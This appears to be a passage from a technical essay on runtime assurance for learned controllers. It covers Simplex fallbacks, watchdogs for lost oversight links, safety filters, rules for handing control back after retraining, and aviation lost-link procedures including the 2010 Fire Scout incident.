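The vehicle can recover from a lost link only if the obstacle is at least D metres away when the link fails. Measured at that moment, the recoverable set shrinks as the timeout grows:

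| Total delay | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Highest recoverable speed 30 m from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 17.1 m | 13.8 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 22.0 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 29.0 m | 10.2 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 48.5 m | 6.3 m/s |

Because the link can fail at any time, the vehicle must always stay inside the smaller set while driving. A long timeout prevents nuisance stops, but it requires the vehicle to drive more slowly or keep larger gaps on every trip, even if the link never fails.

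A graded response recovers some of this distance. If the vehicle stopped accelerating after the first missed heartbeat but still waited for the fifth before braking, it would need 19.1 m instead of 22 m. A single lost heartbeat would then only interrupt acceleration briefly, which passengers would barely notice.

The calculation also qualifies the claim that engineers can change the learned controller without repeating the safety work. If they retrained the network and raised its acceleration limit to 3 m/s², the vehicle would need 23.9 m. The fallback would not change, but a trigger set based on the old figure would be too large.

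### Fallbacks that end the trip

Braking to a standstill is enough in this example because the vehicle is safe once it stops. Zheng and colleagues' review of contingency planning gives a requirement for any fallback that ends the trip. The vehicle must reach the minimal-risk set (the states that count as a minimal risk condition) within a finite time, stay in the safe set all the way there, and then remain in the minimal-risk set. In symbols, if x(k) is the state at step k, there must be a finite step K such that x(k) is in the safe set for every k from 0 to K, and in the minimal-risk set for every k from K onwards.

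The fallback must keep the system in the safe set until it reaches the minimal-risk set, and then keep it there. A car that cuts across a busy lane to reach the hard shoulder can leave the safe set on the way. A car that stops on a hill and then rolls backwards has reached the minimal-risk set but not stayed in it. Circling does not meet the requirement either, so an aircraft also needs a way to land.

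The requirement sets no upper limit on K, so a fallback that took an hour would satisfy it. Engineers have to add a deadline, based for example on how long the battery lasts or the remaining sensors stay accurate. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop", which uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors to stop a car that has lost all external positioning. Position errors accumulate when a car navigates this way, so it has to stop soon.

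It is also difficult to guarantee that the vehicle will have a safe way to stop when it needs one. Pek and Althoff developed a method that checks during driving that the vehicle always has a verified path to a safe state within a fixed time. The guarantee assumes that other road users behave as the model predicts, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If they do not, the emergency stop might cause a collision.

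### Changing commands instead of switching controllers

A switch replaces all the learned controller's commands, even when a small correction would have been enough. The alternative is a filter between the learned controller and the actuators, which changes each unsafe command as little as possible. One such method, active set invariance filtering, uses a barrier function B. This function is positive inside a region where the system can remain safely and falls to zero at its edge. At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the learned controller's own that satisfies

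B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(current state).

The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, limits how much of the remaining margin one step may use up.

If the same vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, now 20 m from the obstacle, and there is no delay, it needs 12.5 m to stop, so its margin B is 7.5 m. With γ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the next step must leave a margin of at least 6.75 m. The neural network's command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², which would leave just under 6 m. The closest acceptable command is to brake gently at about 1 m/s², so the filter sends that. A switch would either pass the acceleration command unchanged or brake at the full 4 m/s².

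Filters therefore give a smoother ride. A switch can flip repeatedly between controllers near the edge of the trigger set, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. However, a filter needs more computing power, and engineers may struggle to find a valid barrier function for a complicated vehicle. If the function is poor, there may be no available command that satisfies the condition in an emergency. Zheng and colleagues also note that a learning controller may fail to develop robust behaviour because the filter keeps hiding its mistakes. People may also find a fixed manoeuvre easier to trust. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because its roll and pull-up matched their training.

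When oversight is lost, a filter can keep a vehicle within limits but does not end the trip. The review cites a system by Singletary and colleagues (2022) for a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link. The on-board software changes the pilot's last known commands just enough to keep the drone inside a permitted area, but something else must eventually land it. Practical designs typically use a filter for small deviations and a switch for when the filter has no acceptable command left.

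### Meeting the US military airworthiness criteria

The US military's airworthiness certification criteria, in MIL-HDBK-516C, implicitly rely on engineers being able to verify a control function directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural controller behind an active set invariance filter could comply. They analysed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in the handbook's sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computer systems and software).

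They found the usual methods impractical for two criteria. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the processing system. Both would require complete coverage of what the neural network might do.

Rowanhill and colleagues instead wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims with evidence at the ends of its branches. The top claim is that the aircraft stays within its safety constraints even when the network outputs an unsafe command. To support it, engineers must show that every command passes through the filter and that the filter's algorithm is reliable and fast enough. They must also show that the barrier functions represent the constraints correctly and that a single command can satisfy all of them at once. The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, including proofs, simulation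 results and expert reviews.

The argument offers only partial compliance with criterion 14.3.3, because the filter prevents only the hazards that its constraints describe. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft away from the ground does not prevent an engine fire. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour, which may raise further difficulties. They propose a way to demonstrate compliance, which an airworthiness authority would still have to accept. They cite Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang (2017), who had made a similar case for a switching design with a simple adaptive controller.

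### Wrong models, weak actuators and false measurements

The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from that model. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes manage only 2 m/s² instead of 4. The vehicle then needs 37.7 m to stop. If the link fails 22 m from the obstacle, where the dry-road model predicts the vehicle can just stop, it hits the obstacle at almost 8 m/s even though the watchdog and the fallback both work as designed. Engineers can always assume poor grip, but the vehicle then has to drive as though every road were wet.

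The fallback also needs enough authority over the actuators. In the phone network that Al-Eryani models, the learned controller balances traffic between cells, and a cell's excess load grows unless something corrects it. If it grows by 8 per cent a step, a fallback must remove at least that much each step just to hold a cell at the edge of overload. In one simulation, phones added genuine extra traffic to a single cell, and the system stayed safe with up to two additional sessions per period but not with five. The monitor measured the load correctly and switched to the fallback when it should have, but the fallback was too weak. Auto GCAS has similar limits. When the aircraft is flying too slowly, it informs the pilot instead of starting a recovery.

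Finally, the monitor needs accurate measurements of whatever safety depends on. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant information to it. If a car's monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same neural network that steers, it will also miss any pedestrian the network fails to detect.

Al-Eryani studied the harder case in which an attacker falsifies some of the measurements. To keep the system safe without interrupting it needlessly, a monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity after discarding any set of measurement channels twice as large as the number the attacker controls. An aircraft with three altimeters, one of which may be false, meets this condition because discarding any two still leaves one to give the altitude. Two altimeters are not enough, because the monitor cannot tell which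 is correct when they disagree.

The proof applies to a linear model. The condition is necessary for safety even when the measurements contain noise, but it guarantees safety only when they contain none. The tests in Al-Eryani's preprint use small simulated networks, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

A monitor that cannot meet the condition can still protect the system by assuming the most dangerous state consistent with its readings. In the two-altimeter aircraft, it would use the lower reading. This causes more nuisance stops, and an attacker who learns how the monitor works can trigger the fallback at will.

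## Giving control back to the neural controller

In the original Simplex design, the decision module disabled the primary controller after one unacceptable command. The fallback then kept control, and only a person could enable the primary controller again. This suited testing a software upgrade, because a rejected command suggested a defect that engineers would want to examine.

The same rule often keeps a machine from finishing its work, because a fallback built only for safety seldom does that work. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback for a small rover brakes, turns to a randomly chosen clear direction and drives that way, regardless of the rover's destination. The fallback for an insulin pump delivers no insulin, which prevents dangerously low blood sugar, but no patient could safely stay on it for long. The architecture therefore lets the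 decision module return control to the neural controller automatically, and it retrains that controller while the fallback is in control.

### A margin for switching back

Phan and colleagues return control to the neural controller only when a reverse-switching condition holds, and this condition is stricter than the one for the neural controller to stay in control. Under the simplest rule, which would return control as soon as the neural controller's next command was acceptable, the two controllers could alternate rapidly near the edge of the trigger set.

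Their rover travels at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.8² ÷ (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m to stop from top speed. It must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the designers allow another 0.01 m for anything protruding between its distance sensors. At top speed, the fallback therefore takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. To get control back, the neural controller needs that distance plus the distance the rover could cover in five steps of 0.1 seconds at top speed:

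0.41 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.81 m.

The extra 0.4 m guarantees that the neural controller will not trigger the fallback again during the next four steps.

The insulin pump's decision module uses a prediction rather than a distance to decide when to return control to the neural controller. It simulates the patient under the neural controller for ten time steps and returns control only if none of the controller's doses would trigger the fallback. This method accounts for what the controller would do, but it depends on the accuracy of the patient model.

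Neither condition affects the safety guarantee, because the decision module still checks every command after the hand-back. But a wider margin keeps the fallback in control for longer. In one set of experiments in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the fallback was in control for 56 time steps with a margin of two steps, 88 with three and 128 with four.

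The fallback must also be able to reach the required margin. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes proofs that a fallback will bring a vehicle from a "safe" state to a "safer" one within a set number of steps. In one pedestrian-crossing scenario, five was the smallest number of steps that was always enough. With assumed sensor fault rates of 33 or 50 per cent, the proof failed altogether. A vehicle with such a sensor might avoid a collision but never reach the margin required for hand-back.

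### Retraining while the fallback drives

An unchanged neural controller may repeat its mistake when it meets the same situation, so the Neural Simplex Architecture retrains it in shadow mode while the fallback is in control. At each time step, the neural controller outputs a command, and the software simulates the result one step ahead without sending the command to the machine. The training algorithm then updates the network with a reward based on that result. For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for a command that would trigger the fallback, 10,000 for one that would reach the target, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the remaining distance.

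Phan and colleagues could have trained the network to copy the fallback, but it might then have become just as unproductive. They also found that a controller needs to be penalized for its mistakes. In tests on an inverted pendulum (a pole that must be kept upright), they replaced each unacceptable command with the fallback's command and trained some networks on the replacement. Those networks produced an unacceptable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own unacceptable commands produced none.

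For the main rover experiment, they started the complete system from 10,000 random positions in a field with 12 round obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested successive versions of the neural controller alone, without a fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
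|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the fallback | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The improvement from these 71,000 updates is large and exceeds what three million further samples of ordinary training achieved. But it built up over hundreds of failures. The fallback was in control for an average of about 156 steps, or 15.6 seconds, in each affected run, so the network that regained control after any one halt had changed relatively little. Progress was also uneven, and after 20,000 updates the controller ran out of time more often than before and had a slightly lower average reward. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so it is unclear how well the corrections would transfer to a new field.

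For the insulin pump, Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first network. The fallback intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the networks without the fallback, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. "Unrecoverable" here refers only to low blood sugar, although the training reward also penalised high readings.

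Retraining this way relies on an accurate simulation. If the controller failed because the rover's wheels slipped on gravel that the model did not include, the simulated samples would leave out the gravel too. Phan and colleagues list such differences between the model and the real machine as future work.

### Requiring progress before each return

A distance margin prevents rapid switching between the neural controller and the fallback but permits a slower cycle. The neural controller may repeatedly drive towards the same obstacle, lose control to the fallback and regain it at a safe distance, so that the vehicle avoids a crash but never reaches its destination.

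*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) presents a re-entry test designed to rule this out. Unlike the rover's network, the paper's learned controller does not change during operation. A score called the storage function measures how far the robot is from completing its task, and is zero at the goal. While the learned controller is in control, each step must reduce the score by a minimum amount. The supervisor detects a bad step only after the robot has taken it, when the score may already have risen. Shahna and colleagues call this increase a debt, and the recovery controller must reduce the score by more than that amount.

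The supervisor returns control only when three conditions hold together:

- The robot is in a region where engineers have certified both that the learned controller may drive and that the recovery controller could take over again.
- The score has fallen by a set amount since the recovery controller took over.
- A minimum time has passed since then.

Suppose the score is 60, its highest possible value, when the recovery controller takes over. The learned controller's worst possible step adds 4 to the score, and the supervisor requires the score to fall by 10 before handing control back. The learned controller therefore regains control at 50 or below. If its next step is bad, the score rises to 54 at most, and the recovery controller must then bring it down to 44. Each cycle starts at least 6 points lower than the one before, so the recovery controller can take over at most 1 + 60 ÷ 6 = 11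 times before the robot reaches the goal. If the supervisor required a fall of only 3, the score could drop from 60 to 57 and return to 60 after a bad step, and this cycle could continue forever.

If the score were the only condition, control could return to the learned controller in a place where nobody has certified it, such as a steep slope, so the region condition is needed as well. The minimum time prevents a hand-back during a brief improvement. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) includes a simulation in which the system entered the safe set after 0.707 seconds and then left it, because the controller's design did not allow for errors in its estimates. A test that accepted the first crossing would have ended the recovery while it was failing. With supervision every 50 milliseconds, as on Shahna and colleagues' robot, a minimum of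 20 checks would keep the recovery controller in control for a full second.

In 20 matched simulations, the robot reached the goal every time with the debt rule and 18 times without it. The other two runs ended because the supervisor had no permitted way to continue, which does not imply a crash. Without the rule, 742 of 796 hand-backs happened before the recovery controller had reduced the debt enough. However, the learned controller and the recovery controller each reached the goal in all 20 runs when used alone, so the simulations do not show that switching between them is better than using either one. A version that never returned control failed in all 20 runs, but Shahna and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because its stopping rule may have caused the failures.

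Shahna and colleagues also tested the supervisor on a 6,000 kg robot in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The recovery controller took over eight times, and each time the robot met the re-entry conditions and returned to learned control. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent. The mathematical guarantee requires exact knowledge of the robot's state and valid certificates for its regions and worst-case debt, and they did not establish these for the real machine.

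### Giving an adaptive controller time to recover

These tests withhold control when the state is worsening, which can be a mistake if the controller is designed to adapt to faults. For example, a wiring fault could make a spacecraft's actuator push in the opposite direction to each command. An adaptive controller has to issue a command and observe the wrong response before it can identify the fault, so the spacecraft turns further off course before it turns back. A safety monitor that latches a fallback as soon as the error grows will interrupt the controller while it is still identifying the fault.

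*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) studied this conflict on a simulated spacecraft. For faults within the range used in training, an adaptive neural controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of those that reversed an actuator and 94.4 per cent of those that made one too strong or too weak. A conventional controller that took no account of faults recovered from none, so it would not have helped as a fallback. But a latching monitor could prevent even the neural controller from recovering.

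Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline for recovering from a disturbance. The monitor lets the controller adapt until then and intervenes if it has not recovered. In the experiments, the controller remained 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the monitor still caught cases in which it failed to recover.

Engineers can derive such a deadline from trial runs by split conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not require them to know how recovery times are distributed. They induce a fault in each of n runs, record the recovery times and sort them from shortest to longest. If they accept that a fraction α of recoveries will overrun, the deadline is the time at position

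⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

in the list, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives this as the standard rank. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the position is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the deadline is the 95th smallest time.

One more fault of the same kind would bring the number of recovery times to 100, and the new time is equally likely to have any rank from shortest to longest. At 95 of the 100 ranks, it is no longer than the 95th shortest of the original times, so the new recovery meets the deadline with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

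If the deadline is eight seconds, the monitor will interrupt up to about 5 per cent of recoveries that would have succeeded later. This controls the rate of nuisance stops but does not account for the harm the spacecraft could suffer during those eight seconds. If the spacecraft would leave the recoverable set after six seconds, the fallback has to take over by then, regardless of the trial results.

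The calculation counts failed recoveries as infinitely long. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest time is finite only if at most four recoveries fail. At a success rate of 94.4 per cent, engineers would expect five or six failures, so they would usually have no finite deadline. They could calibrate on successful runs alone, but the 95 per cent figure would then apply only to faults from which the controller can recover.

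The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers could have collected. Any particular set has only slightly better than an even chance of producing a deadline that covers at least 95 per cent of future recoveries. Using the 98th smallest time as the deadline raises that chance to about 96 per cent, but it also means a longer wait when the controller is going to fail.

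All these figures assume that future faults resemble those in the trial runs. In Shojaei's results, a retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of faults outside the original training range. Four times as much data from the same range made performance worse, while a broader range of training faults improved it. Rushby describes the same difficulty for damaged aircraft in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. Certification has to assume something about the nature and extent of the damage, such as whether a control surface comes off cleanly or stays attached and flaps. He considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions of this kind.

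A monitor can check part of this assumption during operation. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses training runs to estimate the largest change in conditions from which a learning system has recovered safely. A supervisor that detects a larger change could then decide not to wait. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) instead adjusts its uncertainty bounds after each error, correcting more strongly for more serious safety violations. Its guarantees cover the frequency and cost of violations over the long run, so they do not rule out a first violation that destroys the spacecraft.

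Engineers with a good mathematical model may be able to calculate a deadline without trial runs. In *Reach-Stabilize Control*, an adaptive controller started outside the safe set and entered it after 0.528 seconds, while the calculated limit was 2.324 seconds. Such a limit covers every case that fits the model, but a monitor that relied on it would wait more than four times as long as this recovery took.

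### The evidence after retraining

A controller that adapts only in ways its design allows may keep its approval, because engineers tested that adaptation as part of the design. Retraining the network during a halt produces a different controller, and much of the earlier evidence is about the old one.

| Evidence from before the halt | Does it apply to the retrained controller? |
|---|---|
| Verification of the fallback and its recoverable set | Yes, if the machine and its surroundings still match the model |
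| Check that triggers the fallback | Yes, if the new commands stay within the limits it assumes |
| Distance required for hand-back | Yes, on the same condition |
| Prediction of the neural controller's next steps | No, the software has to simulate the new network |
| Certified region and worst-case debt in Shahna and colleagues' test | No, both depend on the learned controller's exact behaviour |
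| Recovery deadline from trial runs | No, unless engineers can limit how much recovery times have changed |
| Record of completed tasks | No, although it may suggest what to test |

Phan and colleagues can retrain the rover's controller without losing their safety guarantee, because the evidence about the fallback still applies. They would need separate evidence that the new controller finishes its trips or uses the fallback less often.

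Engineers can sometimes adjust old evidence to fit a new controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* adds a margin to a statistical threshold to cover the largest change that a policy update could cause. With the same approach, if engineers could show that retraining lengthens no recovery by more than one second, they could extend an eight-second recovery deadline to nine seconds and keep the same coverage. Showing this for a neural network may be harder than repeating the 99 runs.

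The monitor may need replacing too. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a robot arm that stops and locks its joints when a monitor raises an alarm. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs with faults left the safe set. After an update to the learned policy, the monitor raised no alarms in runs from the same sampled starting states. But the monitor depends on both the policy and a learned barrier function, so the absence of alarms after an update is good evidence of safety only if engineers have also confirmed that the monitor still works. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* describes repairing the policy and its certificate together.

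Another option is to keep the learned policy fixed and add a correction around it when the robot's mass or actuators change, as Jayasinghe, Brown and colleagues (2026) do in *Residual Control for Fast Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*. Tests of the policy remain relevant, but engineers still have to test the policy and the correction together.

Automatic retraining leaves almost no time for anyone to test the new network before it takes control. In the 2022 barrier-certificate experiments, the software finished retraining on average 0.285 milliseconds after the system first reached a state that permitted hand-back. The designers saw this delay as a potential obstacle to real-time use but found it short enough for that purpose.

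### Automatic return or a deliberate act

Factory rules normally require a person to reset a stopped machine and a separate deliberate action to start it, whereas Phan and colleagues let software return control within seconds. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) go further and design shields that correct a system's faulty outputs and then hand back control as soon as they can. For some drone missions, no shield could guarantee a return within a fixed number of steps, so the researchers designed one that works with the drone's own controller to recover as soon as possible.

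Returning control automatically is most justified when interventions are short and frequent. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports three test runs of a Simplex design in which the fallback intervened once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds. A person could not assess the situation and approve the return in that time. Requiring approval would turn every one-second correction into a long halt, and operators who had to approve hundreds of returns would probably soon approve them without checking.

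A spacecraft in a stable safe mode can wait for its flight team to recover it. Basilio reports that NASA's Galileo probe entered its "safing" routine four times after launch, and that each time the flight team had to refine and carry out a recovery plan prepared before the mission. With experience, the team developed an efficient process for cases where they could diagnose the cause quickly and the spacecraft had lost little capability. Both conditions concern the spacecraft's internal state, which a test based only on its position and speed would not reveal.

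Automatic hand-back is therefore justified when the system can measure everything that made the intervention necessary, the controller is unchanged and the fallback can take over again at any moment. A drone that strayed too near a wall and has since moved away meets these conditions. The case of the factory technician inside the fence does not, because the robot's sensors may be unable to detect him. A person should also decide whether to hand back control when the cause of the halt is unknown, or when the halt was caused by a sensor that the re-entry test relies on.

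After repeated interventions, returning control to the neural controller may require a person instead of happening automatically. In the worked example of the re-entry test, the recovery controller can take over at most 11 times if the assumptions hold. A twelfth takeover would mean that at least one assumption is false, and the supervisor should then latch the fallback until someone finds out which.

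None of these re-entry tests checks the oversight link. If missing heartbeats triggered the fallback, the vehicle might immediately meet every physical condition for returning control, and the neural controller would resume unsupervised. Designers who want supervision must also require a working link and, if the system relies on a supervisor, check that the supervisor is responding.

Returning control requires more caution if the controller was retrained during the halt. An automatic return can be acceptable if a verified fallback covers every serious hazard, because the worst a poor new controller can do is waste time and trigger the fallback again. If the fallback covers only some hazards, as with an insulin fallback that prevents low blood sugar but not high, somebody should test the new version before it takes control. Until then, the system can return control to the old version if the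 cause of the halt has passed, or stay in fallback for as long as that is safe.

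## Aircraft that lose their control link

A rover can brake and wait for its operators when its fallback takes over, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands, and even a hovering helicopter soon runs out of fuel. The operators of an uncrewed aircraft therefore load a plan before take-off for the rest of the flight if the link is lost. Long experience with these plans shows how to respond to lost oversight, but almost all of them are hand-written, so they provide little evidence about learned control.

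### From the lost signal to the ground

In aviation, loss of the oversight link is called "lost link". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) defines it as an interruption of the control link, or a pilot's inability to control the aircraft, after which the aircraft performs "a predictable or planned maneuver". The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink reports its position and condition. Failure of either counts as lost link. An onboard watchdog can detect a silent uplink, but the aircraft cannot detect whether the ground station is receiving its downlink unless the station sends acknowledgements.

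Once the aircraft detects that it has lost its control link, it has to inform air traffic control, so its transponder, a device that answers radar with a four-digit code, switches to 7400. The FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016) introduced this code but warned that some aircraft would keep sending 7600, the code for a radio failure. The United Kingdom has since adopted 7400. Flightradar24 notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not officially recognised the code and that the European rules of the air have no equivalent for drones.

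An aircraft that loses its control link usually waits before changing course, because most dropouts are brief. If the wait is too short on a route with patchy satellite coverage, the aircraft may repeatedly turn for home and then resume its mission when the link returns, using fuel each time.

If the link stays down, the aircraft follows its programmed route. The route often leads back to base, where a radio signal can reach the aircraft without a satellite, but some aircraft continue along their planned mission path instead. According to the FAA's *5-2-6. UNMANNED AIRCRAFT SYSTEMS (UAS) LOST LINK*, a lost-link procedure should specify at least the route, the altitudes, the points where the aircraft will orbit, how people will communicate, and where the flight will end if recovery is not feasible.

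Orbiting gives the crew time to repair an antenna or move to another ground station, but fuel sets a limit. Suppose a drone reaches its orbit point with 40 kg of fuel and burns 10 kg an hour. If it needs 12 kg to reach the runway and land, and its operator requires a reserve of 8 kg, it can orbit for

(40 − 12 − 8) ÷ 10 = 2 hours.

After that, the aircraft must head for the runway, whether or not anyone has restored the link. If it stays until it has also used up the reserve, it leaves the recoverable set even though it is still flying normally.

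Landing without a pilot requires an automatic landing system, which some aircraft lack. If an aircraft has no such system, or no runway is within reach, the last resort is flight termination, which deliberately ends the flight and usually destroys the aircraft. The termination system may cut the engine, open a parachute or steer the aircraft into an empty area. *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text, says that an aircraft without redundant systems may need an independent termination system that a person can activate. Such a system needs its own radio receiver, since the ordinary link may have failed. It also has to resist false triggers, which would cause a crash.

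Planners often use the same location for holding and termination. A U.S. Air Force document for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small surveillance drone, lists a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point". The crew also send the aircraft there if they lose voice communications but can still control it. If communications fail before launch, the drone stays on the runway, because standing still on the ground is safe.

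### Why air traffic control needs a predictable aircraft

Human air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving instructions, which a drone that has lost its link can't follow. They have to move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know where it will go and when it will turn.

Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, measured how much warning air traffic controllers need before a drone that has lost its link changes course. In a simulation of high-altitude traffic, controllers saw a drone's lost-link code, 7400, and received its planned route either one or four minutes later. The drone left its original course two or four minutes after they received the route. When it turned after two minutes, many controllers had not yet entered the new route into their system. The controllers said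 they could tolerate waiting four minutes for the route but preferred one, and they wanted at least four minutes between receiving it and the turn.

Thompson and colleagues recommend delivering the route within two minutes and allowing at least four more before any turn. A drone flying at 110 knots, about the cruising speed of a Predator, would cover 11 nautical miles (20 km) in those six minutes. A slow response can be safer for an aircraft in controlled airspace, whereas a car's watchdog must trigger braking within a fraction of a second. The aircraft should still detect the lost link quickly, so that its transponder code changes early.

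*UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, reports a NASA experiment in which 12 retired air traffic controllers handled busy traffic around Los Angeles that included one drone. In different runs, the drone lost its link and then turned for home after one minute, turned for home after eight minutes, or kept to its course with a slight change in altitude. In another run the drone made an emergency landing, and in another nothing went wrong. The procedures made no statistically significant difference to how often aircraft came too close together, how long they took to cross the sector or how heavy the workload felt. Participants still preferred the drone to keep to its course, and preferred the eight-minute return to the one-minute return.

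Fern and colleagues advise caution about the null result. The participants were highly experienced, every run included a drone, and no procedure was designed to be disruptive. Twelve participants are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment tested procedures that the drone followed exactly, with a pilot on the radio to explain them, so it provides no evidence about an aircraft that departs from its procedure.

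The need for predictability also limits how useful a learned controller can be after the link is lost. A neural network might account for wind and traffic and find a shorter or safer way home than the programmed route, but nobody on the ground could tell other pilots where the aircraft was going. Unless the aircraft can transmit its new plan, a mediocre route that air traffic control already has is better.

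### Rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation regulations covers most commercial drones and requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight or obtain an individual waiver. Larger uncrewed aircraft have generally flown under a certificate of waiver or authorization, which contains the lost-link procedure for that aircraft and operation, so procedures vary. RTCA, a standards body, has published more uniform guidance as DO-400, but Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* notes that it becomes official only if the FAA adopts it.

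Part 108 would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where lost-link behaviour matters much more. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The law requires the agency to issue it by 7 December 2026 (AVweb, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A Department of Transportation official said at an industry event that the final rule would closely match what was already public (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual permission for such flights.

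The proposal would also require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if the crewed aircraft do not broadcast their position. This rule could be hard to rely on when a drone has lost its link, because a pilot who has not seen the drone cannot give way, and the drone's operator can no longer steer it clear.

European rules depend on the risk of the flight. For low-risk flights, the EU's drone product regulation, 2019/945, requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with less danger to other people. Two further classes, C5 and C6, need a termination system that is independent of the automatic flight control and forces the drone to descend.

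Riskier operations need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The method that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends surrounds the planned flight area with a contingency volume, where the drone can hover, return or land after something goes wrong. If the drone is about to leave this volume, the operator must treat the flight as out of control and end it. This rule gives flight termination a definite trigger, which a fuel limit alone does not. A buffer on the ground outside the contingency volume must be large enough to contain the crash.

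### The Fire Scout over Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tonnes, in southern Maryland. About 75 minutes into the flight, the ground operators lost the link. The helicopter should have flown back to base automatically. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington (Cavas, 2010, *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma*).

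The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land, which it did without damage. IEEE Spectrum, citing the New York Times, reports that they had lost control for about 30 minutes. Fighters were about to take off to intercept the helicopter. Admiral James Winnefeld, who was responsible for defending the airspace, later said he had faced a choice between letting it run out of fuel, in the hope that it would come down in a field, and shooting it down, possibly over a populated area.

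The Fire Scout transmitted a lost-communications code, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), so air traffic controllers knew that the link had failed. But they could no longer use the planned route to predict where the helicopter would go.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures. The Register reported, with the qualifier "apparently", that a command arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine and that the software abandoned the routine. If that is correct, the fault depended on timing, which makes it hard to find in tests.

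If software is vulnerable for 0.1 seconds each time it starts the routine, and commands still get through a failing link once every ten seconds, each lost link has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the fault. The chance that fifty tests would all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the fleet could fly for more than 1,000 hours before such an incident. Engineers can find a fault like this much sooner by sending commands at many different moments around the start of the routine. Latching the lost-link routine, so that one stray command cannot cancel it, would prevent this particular failure.

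The Navy grounded the Fire Scouts and required engineers to identify the fault and write a software change before normal testing resumed. It also imposed operating restrictions to prevent a repeat (FlightGlobal, 2010). It planned to resume flights on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, where the large test range and sparse population would limit the harm from a second failure while the correction was still unproven. Flights in Maryland could restart only after engineers had validated the new software, which was due for installation in early October.

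According to a later FlightGlobal report, the Fire Scout returned to flight on 10 October with the restrictions and updated software in place. It is unclear whether any Fire Scout had flown at Yuma in the meantime. The Navy both ran the tests and decided when they could resume, although it had to coordinate with the FAA over civil airspace.

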